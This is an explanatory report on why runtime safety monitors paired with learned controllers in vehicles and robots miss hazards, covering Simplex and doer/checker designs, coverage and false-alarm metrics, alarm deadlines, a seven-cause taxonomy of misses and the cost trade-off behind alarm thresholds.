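# Why runtime safety monitors miss hazards in learned controllers, and what a missed detection costs

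## Learned controllers, runtime monitors and what counts as a miss

A runtime monitor watches another system in operation and raises an alarm when it classifies the situation as unsafe. In this report, that system is a learned controller, a program that chooses the actions of a car, an aircraft or a robot and learned to do so from training data. Most learned controllers are neural networks. An alarm triggers a fallback, such as emergency braking, a stop or a switch to a simpler controller. A hazard is a situation that will lead to harm unless something intervenes. A missed detection, or miss, occurs when a hazard arises and the monitor raises no alarm or raises one too late to help. A false alarm is one raised when no intervention was needed.

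Monitors miss hazards for many reasons, from faulty sensors to rules that leave out a whole kind of danger. Safety engineers usually treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. The causes and consequences of a miss both depend on what counts as one, and published studies use the term for rather different events.

### Why engineers put a monitor beside the controller

In conventional safety engineering, engineers specify what a component must do, derive a design from that specification, and verify that the finished component matches. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that a neural network has no such design, so the verifier has nothing to compare it with. Developers train a network to recognize pedestrians from examples, without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime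 Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add that developers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

Retraining adds to the problem. Established practice is to change a safety-critical system rarely and record every change. Car makers instead keep training their networks on data from their fleets, and a new set of weights comes with no record of how the network's behavior has changed. Road testing is not a practical substitute for that record, because some self-driving vehicles must achieve accident rates so low that demonstrating them would take an impractical amount of driving.

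The usual response is to treat the controller as untrustworthy and pair it with something simpler. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The engineer can run the fast program, prevent it from adding, altering or deleting items, and check in a single pass that the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the combined system always sorts correctly, however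 bad the fast program is.

Control is harder because often no test can establish whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the simple controller could recover, and lets the command through if it would. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

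In a closely related arrangement, called doer/checker, the doer proposes actions and the checker can block them, sometimes by shutting off the output, but there is no second full controller to take over. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, recommended a design of this type, which they called a monitor/actuator pair, to separate a self-driving car's most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. The arrangement works only if the doer cannot overrule the checker. Similar designs have reached production. The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI driving system in parallel with a "classical safety stack", according to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, an article from the supplier, Nvidia.

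One pass through a list shows whether the sorting program put it in order, but no comparable test shows whether one of these vehicles is safe in traffic. The monitor therefore has to rely on a partial check, which can miss hazards.

### One cycle, from sensor to outcome

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the whole sequence on a small rover driven along laboratory corridors. A neural network steered the rover, while the monitor and the trusted controller ran in an isolated part of the same computer. The cycle repeated every 100 milliseconds.

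1. **Sense.** A LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, scans the surroundings. The software discards points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances: ahead, and 45 degrees to either side.
2. **Judge.** The monitor compares those distances with the boundaries of three nested safety zones.
3. **Alarm.** An obstacle inside a zone triggers the response for that zone.
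4. **Fallback.** In the outer two zones the trusted controller caps the speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.
5. **Outcome.** The rover stops short of the obstacle, or it does not.

When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. They also commanded the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, to check that the zones left enough room for braking. They recorded no misses and no false alarms, but this is modest evidence because they staged only a handful of dangers in a corridor. They kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have repeatedly stopped the rover unnecessarily.

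The fallback is often the weak part of such a design. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that it is hard to build a simple backup controller without machine learning for a system that depends on cameras, so designers tend to rely on emergency braking or a human driver. A rover can stop almost anywhere, but braking hard on a motorway may itself be dangerous, and a human may not react fast enough.

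### What monitors watch

The rover's monitor watched **physical state**, meaning distances, speeds, or quantities computed from them such as time to collision, the time left before impact if nothing changes. A typical rule compares the vehicle's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a more mathematical rule for a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. They collected the two angles and two angular velocities in a vector x and computed xᵀPx, where the matrix P describes a region from which the simple controller can recover. The network stayed in charge while this number was below 1. Above 1, the simple controller took over and kept control until the number fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, since a single bad command could carry the pendulum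 out of the recoverable region. The experimenters left that step out because computing time was short and the problem never occurred in their trials.

Rules of this kind are easy to understand, but they use little information about the scene. A laser return does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, as Ferreira and colleagues note, and a vehicle that stopped for every object would hardly move.

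Other monitors check the **novelty of the input** and flag images unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. One method trains a separate network to compress and rebuild normal images; if it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unusual. But novelty is only a rough proxy for error. Dario and colleagues stress that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

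A monitor can also look at **the controller's own uncertainty or internal signals**. The most obvious signal, the confidence score that a classifier attaches to its answer, is a poor one. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified around 4,000 of them as digits with a score between 0.95 and 1. An alternative is to record which artificial neurons switch on during training and raise an alarm when a new input produces a pattern absent from the record. Such an alarm means that the input is unlike the training data, but the network's answer may still be correct.

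Finally, a monitor can check the controller's outputs against **a formal rule**, though it will miss any hazard the rule doesn't cover. The rule may concern perception, for example that an object should not flicker in and out of existence between video frames, or it may concern actions. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) describes a design in which the controller must submit an argument that each proposed action is safe, and the monitor checks the argument before the action reaches the brakes or steering.

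### Four outcomes, and the definition of coverage

Scoring a monitor requires knowing, for each episode (one complete trip or test run), whether the controller would have crashed on its own and whether the monitor raised an alarm in time.

| | Alarm in time | No alarm, or none in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller alone would crash** | Prevented accident | Miss |
| **Controller alone would stay safe** | False alarm | Correct silence |

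One awkward case does not fit. The monitor may raise a timely alarm, the fallback may act on it, and the vehicle may crash anyway. Terrosi and colleagues, who studied a simulated car with a LiDAR-based monitor, sort episodes by their result and so place this case with the misses, under "accident states". Their measure of a monitor's worth follows the same logic:

coverage = accidents the monitor and its fallback prevent ÷ accidents the controller would cause alone

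Coverage depends on both the monitor and the fallback, and it can differ a good deal from the rate at which the monitor detects hazards. Suppose a controller on its own would crash in 100 test runs. With the monitor switched on, 12 of those runs produce no alarm, 5 produce an alarm too late to prevent the crash, and 3 produce a timely alarm but the fallback is inadequate. The other 80 end safely, so coverage is 80 per cent. A researcher who counts timely alarms would report 83 per cent for the same monitor, and one who counts any alarm before impact would report 88 per cent. Researchers using any of these three measures might describe the remaining runs as the monitor's failures.

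False alarms need a different denominator from coverage, and Terrosi and colleagues divide them by the number of safe moments at which the monitor could have raised one. A run can contain many false alarms but at most one crash, so one cannot directly compare a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent with a coverage of 80 per cent.

Multiplying the controller's hazard rate by one minus the monitor's coverage seems to give the accident rate of the whole vehicle. With one hazard every 10,000 kilometres and 80 per cent coverage, that would be one accident every 50,000 kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues warn against using the same coverage figure for a retrained controller, because the new controller may create different kinds of hazard, including kinds that the monitor handles badly.

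### A missed pedestrian is not yet a missed hazard

Much of the research on monitors concerns perception, where "miss" has a second meaning. An object detector is the part of the driving software that finds pedestrians, cars and bicycles in an image. Cheng and colleagues list four ways it can be wrong: it can overlook an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class, or get the size wrong. An overlooked pedestrian is a missed detection by the detector, but not necessarily by the monitor.

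Whether a monitor has missed something depends on what it is meant to detect. If a camera network fails to detect someone stepping off the kerb, but a LiDAR monitor picks up the obstacle and brakes in time, the monitor has worked despite the network's failure. If the monitor raises no alarm and the car hits the person, it has failed too. If the pedestrian is instead on the far pavement, walking away from the road, the network has made the same mistake but there is no hazard. A monitor that guards against collisions is then correct to raise no alarm, while a monitor meant to catch perception errors would score a miss if it raised none.

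Perception errors differ greatly in their consequences. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian in the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change how the car drives. They also cite research on an obstacle detector whose errors endangered the car only at certain speeds and distances. A monitor's miss rate therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs or impending accidents, and a low miss rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on the others.

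During a drive, the monitor also has no ground truth for whether a pedestrian is really there, so it has to infer errors, for instance by comparing two sensors or by comparing successive frames, which takes time.

### When an alarm stops being useful

Consider a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stationary lorry. The controller has not registered the lorry and will not brake. Assume that 0.5 seconds pass between the alarm and full braking, and that the car then decelerates at 7 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

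d = v·t + v² ÷ 2a = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 metres

At 50 km/h the car covers 20.7 metres in about 1.5 seconds. That is the deadline for the alarm.

| Distance to the lorry at the alarm | Time to collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27.8 m | 2.0 s | Stops 7.1 m short |
| 20.7 m | 1.5 s | Stops at the lorry's bumper |
| 15 m | 1.1 s | Hits it at 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 0.7 s | Hits it at 44 km/h |
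| 6.9 m | 0.5 s | Hits it at 50 km/h |

Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car with a top speed of 50 km/h. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash and counted every earlier alarm as false. An alarm three seconds before the car would hit a lorry therefore counts as false, even though the monitor has correctly detected a lorry in the car's path.

On the assumptions above, a monitor that first registers the lorry at the two-second mark has half a second to spare. Cheng and colleagues give ten frames per second as a realistic rate for a driving system, so half a second is five frames. If the monitor waits for six consistent frames to avoid false alarms, it will detect the lorry but raise the alarm too late to prevent the crash.

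If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the braking demand at which the emergency phase begins under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), its stopping distance grows to 31.1 metres. An alarm two seconds ahead, which was comfortably early on the dry road, is now followed by a collision at about 18 km/h. Engineers could classify this as a failed fallback, because the alarm met its deadline, or as an alarm that was late for that road. The classification depends on the deceleration used to set the deadline, so a study that separates late alarms from failed fallbacks needs to state that figure.

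A late alarm can still reduce the harm from a crash. Under the Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), the purpose of emergency braking is to "avoid or mitigate the severity" of a collision. An alarm 15 metres from the lorry cuts the impact speed from 50 to 32 km/h, which removes nearly three-fifths of the car's kinetic energy before it hits. A coverage figure counts that episode as a crash, the same as one in which the monitor never raised an alarm.

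## Hazard analyses and reviews: how the causes of misses are classified and counted

Before anyone drives the vehicle, engineers can look for the causes of missed hazards by asking what could mislead the network, what the monitor's rule leaves out and which assumptions might fail on the road. This produces a list of possible causes but doesn't show how often each one occurs. Most published lists classify failures of the controller, so engineers have to work out what each failure means for the monitor.

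### Inputs that mislead a network

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues sorts the inputs that threaten a perception network into these groups:

- **In-distribution errors.** The network gets an ordinary image wrong. Even the best classifier they cite for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was wrong on about 9 per cent of test images.
- **Novelty.** The object belongs to no category the network knows. A dog crosses the road in front of a network whose training data had no label for dogs, so no answer it can give is correct.
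- **Covariate shift.** Familiar things look different because a sensor is failing or the light or weather has changed.
- **Semantic shift.** The object belongs to a known category but has unusual features or surroundings. Examples are an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when the training pictures date from summer.
- **Adversarial inputs.** Someone alters the scene to deceive the network, for instance by painting black lines that it takes for lane markings.

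A monitor that handles one group may be useless against another. Simple image statistics can reveal water droplets on a lens or bad lighting, but they tend to miss novel objects and semantic shifts. A network that reconstructs images is more likely to detect semantic shifts, though it may not have learned the same features as the network it monitors. Adversarial inputs are likely to evade any general-purpose monitor.

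These groups describe the input but don't show whether anyone is in danger. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a hazard analysis to find the speeds, distances and other conditions in which a wrong prediction matters, and building monitors for those conditions. They found no machine-learning monitor designed that way.

### Hazards without a fault

The car industry has separate standards for broken components and for components that work as designed but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a flipped bit in memory. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), ISO 21448 adds incomplete requirements and technical limitations, two sources of danger that mostly fall outside the older ISO 26262.

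Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, set out the chain of cause and effect behind ISO 21448. Applied to the car and the stationary lorry, it runs like this:

1. The object detector has an **insufficiency**: it is poor at recognising lorries in rain.
2. Heavy rain, the **triggering condition**, activates that weakness, and the detector overlooks the lorry.
3. The error passes through the prediction and planning software and produces **hazardous behaviour**: the car does not brake.
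4. Harm follows if the lorry is in the car's lane and nobody reacts in time.

A monitor could watch for the rain, the overlooked lorry or the lack of braking. A rain monitor can warn early, but it won't raise an alarm if the detector overlooks a lorry in sunshine. A monitor that watches for the lack of braking covers more causes but has less time to act.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main addition to the standard is to define hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach. The car can make up for missing the lorry in one frame by braking harder a moment later, but if the detector keeps missing it, the car no longer has enough distance to stop. The analyst first works out which interruptions of braking would cause a collision, then works backwards to the patterns of detector errors that would cause those interruptions. The resulting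 safety requirement limits how often those patterns may occur.

The hazard analyses also separate conditions that affect the sensors from conditions that affect the harm. A lorry's colour, for example, changes the camera image but not the consequences of a crash. Road friction affects whether the car can stop, but it doesn't change the camera input. A monitor that relies on the camera alone may therefore detect the lorry correctly and still get the deadline for its alarm wrong.

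Some analysts put network errors and hardware failures in the same fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of simpler ones. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system in which a learned component must recognise a sign. The tree lists failure to confirm the sign as insufficient performance, separate from random hardware failure. This distinction matters for a monitor because a hardware check can pass while the network overlooks the sign.

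In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) catalogued errors in automated driving from 32 public videos of road tests, which ran a little over ten hours and covered vehicles from nine brands. Many of the videos showed both the road and a display of what the driving software perceived, so an observer could spot differences between them. They found 71 driving scenarios with an error. In 62 of these (87 per cent), they judged that a collision or other hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently.

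Their catalogue has 16 types of error in four categories: how the software represents its surroundings, follows traffic rules, plans its motion and determines whether conditions are within its design limits. A LiDAR monitor that brakes for nearby obstacles offers some protection if the software overlooks an object, but if the car fails to give way, the monitor offers little protection until another vehicle is already close. The 87 per cent is a weaker result than the catalogue because it depends on which drives people chose to publish and on the observers' judgement of what might have happened.

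### From losses to monitor rules

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses engineers want to prevent and works down to the control actions that could lead to them. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022), Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues used STPA to derive monitors for a simulated emergency braking system.

| Step | Example for emergency braking |
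|---|---|
| Loss | Death or injury in a collision |
| Hazard | The car is too close to the most important object ahead |
| System constraint | The car must always keep a safe distance from that object |
| Unsafe control action | The controller sends no braking signal although a collision is imminent |
| Causal factor | Wrong sensor data, a flawed control algorithm or a delayed message |
| Monitor | A check on the data, on the controller's behaviour or on the network that carries messages |

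Whether a control action is unsafe depends on context, such as whether the road is dry or snowy. Gautham and colleagues therefore describe scenarios in which a variable departs from its expected value and an assumption fails. They inject those departures into the simulation to find the boundary where the system becomes unsafe, and derive the monitor's rule from that boundary.

They place monitors at several levels because one unsafe action can have several origins. In their system, the braking controller sends the speed controller a message about how hard it is braking, so that the speed controller can stop accelerating. If that message arrives late, the braking controller may still have made the right decision. A check on that decision would then find nothing wrong, but a network monitor could detect the delay.

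STPA makes it possible to trace why each monitor exists, but analysts can only write rules for hazards they have thought of. Another approach is to look for categories in records of past failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes software that groups failures automatically and gives the groups to a monitor built on a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text. The monitor scored better with the groups than without them on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. This approach can still miss new kinds of failure, because the logs contain no examples of them.

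### Assumptions that have to hold on the road

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller is safe in a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The proof applies to the real vehicle only while the model's assumptions hold, and a monitor can check those. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed while avoiding obstacles. They list six assumptions:

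- **A1:** the vehicle's current state is one from which the proof succeeded;
- **A2:** the vehicle moves as the model predicts;
- **A3:** the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a limit;
- **A4:** the errors in the measured distance and heading to the pipeline stay within limits;
- **A5:** the detector overlooks no obstacle;
- **A6:** the detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

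Demanding all six at every moment would make the monitor too cautious. If the detector reports no obstacle, the accuracy of obstacle distances is irrelevant and there can be no phantom obstacle. If it does report one, A5 drops out. The conditions are therefore:

no obstacle reported: A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5

obstacle reported: A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6

The symbol ∧ means "and". (The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, but this version follows the written explanation.)

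Assumption A5 is the difficult one to check because the monitor has no ground truth. Ruchkin and colleagues propose to estimate a probability for each assumption and combine them. The probabilities can't simply be multiplied because the failures aren't independent. Murky water, for example, can cause a missed obstacle, a phantom obstacle and a wrong distance together. Their paper sets out a plan and reports no miss rate.

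Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, apply similar reasoning to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate. For each claim in the argument, they ask what evidence from operation would undermine it. For an object detector they list nine kinds of evidence, including camera images unlike the test images, a camera that has not been calibrated for more than six months, and an unapproved software version. Their "monitors" include maintenance records and incident reports. People normally review an alert and may then restrict the vehicles or ground the fleet.

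One of their triggers is a rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles that is 10 per cent higher than in testing. Such a small excess is hard to distinguish from random variation. If testing gave two misses per 1,000 miles, and misses continued to occur independently at that rate, about a third of all 1,000-mile periods would still contain three or more. The fleet would need to drive about 200,000 miles, with about 400 expected misses, before a 10 per cent excess stood two standard deviations above the expected count. Somebody would also have to find the pedestrians that the detector missed.

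### Seven causes

The closest thing to a published taxonomy of monitor misses is in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. The team held workshops with experts and collected 17 "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt an argument that a monitor makes a system safe. The list mixes causes of misses with weaknesses in the evidence, such as incomplete testing, so it can't be used directly to classify crashes.

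The grouping below combines that list with the methods above; none of these sources uses it in this form. Each of the first six causes can explain a single crash.

1. **The rule does not describe the hazard.** This is a specification gap. The monitor checks the distance to vehicles ahead in the car's own lane, and the controller steers into a lorry alongside. The monitor works correctly and stays silent. A survey of robotics, *Physical AI* (2026), has a milder example, in which a robot grasps the wrong cup and a monitor of its sensors and hardware raises no alarm.

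2. **The sensors do not show the hazard, or the monitor shares the controller's blind spot.** Low sun washes the lorry out of the camera image, and both controller and monitor depend on that camera. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes a single overlooked object, which may result from degraded input or poor synchronisation, from a region that the sensors never cover because of where they are mounted. A second system helps if its weaknesses differ from the first. When Fu and colleagues ran different driving programs on the same simulated scene, one detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while another did so as soon as the cyclist reached the junction.

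3. **The monitored signal does not track danger.** The monitor looks for unusual images. The lorry is an ordinary white one on a clear day, so the image scores as normal, but the network overlooks it anyway. The mismatch also works the other way, and *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that it would be impractical to trigger an emergency manoeuvre for every perception error.

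4. **A threshold or filter suppresses the alarm.** The monitor's risk score rises to 0.7 as the car nears the lorry, but the alarm threshold is 0.8. Or the monitor waits for six consistent frames, and spray from the road interrupts the sequence after four. Thresholds may also behave differently outside the data used to set them. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot controllers, a threshold chosen for 5 per cent false alarms produced 26.5 per cent in the final evaluation. An engineer who raises the threshold in response will suppress some correct alarms too.

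5. **The alarm comes too late.** The monitor detects the lorry two seconds before impact, but its data are 0.6 seconds old. The alarm arrives at 1.4 seconds, just after the 1.5-second deadline for a car at 50 km/h on a dry road. *The Safety Shell* (2023) makes the same point about planning: when the software detects an object very late, there may be no safe path left to choose.

6. **The fallback fails, or someone overrules it.** The alarm arrives in time and the car begins to brake. The driver, who thinks this is a mistake, presses the accelerator and cancels the braking. The crash lowers coverage just as a miss would.

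The seventh cause acts on the rate of misses, and no single crash can establish it.

7. **The controller, the vehicle or the environment changes, and with it the mix of hazards.** A retrained controller begins to overlook lorries with unusual loads, or an operator moves its cars to an area where lorries often stop in the road. The monitor is the same as before but now faces more of the hazards it handles badly.

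| Cause | Nearest entry in Bloomfield and colleagues' list |
|---|---|
| 1. Gap in the rule | Incomplete requirements |
| 2. Sensors or shared blind spot | Too little independence between sensor and monitor |
| 3. Signal does not track danger | Confidence measures without enough validation |
| 4. Threshold or filter | Monitor not sensitive enough |
| 5. Late alarm | Checks or recovery sometimes take too long |
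| 6. Fallback fails or is overruled | Human role after a monitor failure left unaddressed |
| 7. Change | Monitor out of date |

The match is loosest for the sixth cause. Bloomfield and colleagues did not develop that part of their argument because, they reasoned, recovery actions used conventional software and engineers already know how to assure such software. That is reasonable for the software, but it leaves open whether the fallback suits the situation.

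The grouping also assumes that the monitor runs as its designers intended. Bloomfield and colleagues list coding errors, security problems and inconsistent data passing between components as further reasons for doubt. An investigator who finds one of these should record it separately, since a crashed monitor process is an ordinary fault and may need a different remedy.

Investigators also can't infer the cause of an incident from its outcome. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes 12 solved software incidents in autonomous heavy vehicles. Three involved the same class of defect, in how the software managed its internal states, but two left the vehicle stalled and the third bypassed a safeguard against rolling over.

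### What to count, and who decides

A miss rate needs a unit, and a rate per frame doesn't distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped car. The moving car's tracking software remembers an object through brief gaps in detection, but loses it after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more consecutive misses lead to a crash. Two drives of 1,000 frames with 14 missed frames each would both have a frame miss rate of 1.4 per cent. The tracker would bridge every miss in the first drive if they were scattered singly, but the second drive would end in a crash if its misses came in a row as the car approached the stopped one.

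Episodes are a better unit than kilometres for accidents. Operators can use a per-kilometre rate to estimate how many accidents to expect, but that rate depends on both the monitor's performance and the difficulty of the route. Two missed hazards in 10,000 kilometres could be two out of 100 hazards on city streets or two out of ten on a quiet motorway.

Reviewers also have to decide what the correct output was. Fu and colleagues judged overlooked objects against what was physically there, speeding against the traffic rules, and plans that seemed too cautious against human intuition. Observers can usually agree on whether a lorry was there, but they may well disagree about what counts as too cautious. False alarms are also hard to identify, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false or may have prevented a crash. *Physical AI* therefore calls for evidence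 independent of the outcome. Rerunning the same episode without the intervention is one way to get it.

The share of alarms that come too late also needs to be compared with the share expected from random timing. In some of the robot tasks in *RESCUE*, the last moment at which intervention could help came so early that an alarm at a random time would have been too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures. A monitor with a similar share of late alarms has not shown that it times alarms better than chance, but the task may have left it very little time.

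A review can assign each miss one cause or several. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists factors in 30 unsuccessful simulated episodes. The fallback was insufficient in all 30, traffic was dense in 21, and detection was late or absent in nine. Because the categories overlap, the counts for these and the other contributing factors total 108.

Overlapping factors preserve more information, but their shares don't sum to 100 per cent. The alternative is to assign each episode to the earliest cause in the chain. The nine episodes with late or absent detection would then count as detection failures, leaving at most 21 for the fallback. The first method counts the fallback as a factor in every episode, while the second counts it as the cause of at most 70 per cent of the same episodes. Neither figure shows how many episodes a better fallback would have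 saved.

### Categories from 445 dives

In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz built their categories from the dive records of *Sentry*, an autonomous underwater vehicle that scientists use to survey the deep sea. After each dive, its operators write a short account of the goals, what happened and why the dive ended. The study covers 445 deployments, totalling about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres of travel.

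They describe each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human. The condition records when the failure occurred, whether it was constant or intermittent, and which state of the vehicle or its surroundings it was connected to. The effect is an aborted mission, a departure from expected behaviour, or a gradual deterioration that has not yet changed the behaviour.

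| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departure from plan, mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

The vehicle failed on 43 per cent or 5 per cent of its deployments, depending on the definition of failure. Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the plan as a "failure event", and most of these events did not stop the vehicle from completing its mission.

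They used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to classify the accounts. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, or 68 per cent, and the authors settled the other 123 by hand. Whenever the models differed over whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o classified it as a failure and Claude classified it as a success despite a problem. Much of that disagreement was about the definition of failure, and a clearer instruction might have removed it.

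Percentage agreement can also flatter the coders. If two people each label 90 per cent of misses "late alarm" at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, two coders who classify at random would score zero, and two who agree perfectly would score one. Agreement between language models needs particularly careful interpretation, because models with similar training may make the same mistake.

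Thierauf and Scheutz report that hardware failures were the most common, but no single cause accounted for a majority. They conclude that a monitor that checks only for hardware faults would miss a substantial share of failures. This is a sound reason to monitor for other causes too, but their published table gives outcomes without counts for each cause, so it can't be used to estimate that share. They also found causal links hard to establish from written records alone. The study does not measure monitor misses, because the records describe what went wrong with the vehicle whether or not a monitor raised an alarm.

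### Shares and rates

Suppose a monitor faces 100 hazards, 80 of type A and 20 of type B, and misses four of each.

| | Hazards | Misses | Share of all misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80 | 4 | 50% | 5% |
| Type B | 20 | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 8 | 100% | 8% |

Hazard types A and B account for equal shares of the misses, but the monitor is four times as likely to miss a type B hazard as a type A hazard. Investigators can calculate only the shares from crash reports. To calculate the miss rates, they also need to know how many hazards of each type the monitor caught, and successful interventions are often recorded less thoroughly than crashes.

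The same figures illustrate the seventh cause. If the mix changes to 50 hazards of each type but the miss rate for each type stays the same, the monitor will miss 2.5 of type A and 10 of type B on average, and its overall miss rate will rise from 8 to 12.5 per cent.

Because the counts are small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals (Wilson's method) are wide, at about 2 to 12 per cent for type A and about 8 to 42 per cent for type B. The monitor probably does worse on type B, but eight misses are too few to establish by how much. A count of zero also needs an interval, because a monitor that misses none of 60 hazards could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5 per cent.

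These intervals assume that the hazards are independent. Fourteen missed frames from one approach to a lorry are a single event, and counting them as 14 would make the interval far too narrow. The same applies, less obviously, to 14 episodes that differ only in the lorry's colour.

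## Cost analysis: why a miss and a false alarm are weighed differently

Engineers can nearly always reduce a monitor's misses by lowering its alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Where the threshold should be therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often hazards occur, as well as on the miss rate.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Suppose a monitor estimates the probability p that the current situation is a hazard. Let C_miss be the cost of silence when there is a hazard, and C_false the cost of an alarm when there is none. The costs can be in money, injuries or lost time, provided that both use the same unit. Assume for now that the fallback always works, so that a correct alarm costs nothing, and that correct silence costs nothing either. Then:

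expected cost of an alarm = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of silence = p × C_miss

An alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out this rule for any system that sorts cases into two classes. If the two errors cost the same, the monitor should brake when the probability of a hazard is above 50 per cent. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, so the monitor should brake even when it is 99.8 per cent sure that nothing is wrong. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

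A real fallback may prevent only a fraction r of the harm. An alarm then avoids r × C_miss, and the threshold becomes C_false ÷ (C_false + r × C_miss). With r at one half and the same cost ratio, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. In *Dual Stress* (2026), full braking at the alarm avoided 82 of 85 simulated collisions, and a fallback that effective hardly changes the threshold.

When the fallback is useless, r is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so an alarm is never worth raising. Engineers can't repair such a system by adjusting the monitor's sensitivity. In one encounter in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based monitor requested braking when animals were crossing the road, but the software that chose between plans scored the driving network's own plan higher. The car kept going, and later braking did not prevent the collisions.

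### When hazards are rare

Consider a monitor that detects 99 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe situations. If one decision in 100,000 involves a hazard, the expected results for 100,000 decisions are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **No hazard** | 1,000 | 98,999 | 99,999 |

The monitor raises about 1,010 false alarms for every hazard it catches. Even with a perfect fallback, it is better than no monitor only if a miss costs at least 1,010 times as much as a false alarm. In general, with prevalence π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the monitor pays when

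C_miss ÷ C_false > (1 − π) × f ÷ (π × d)

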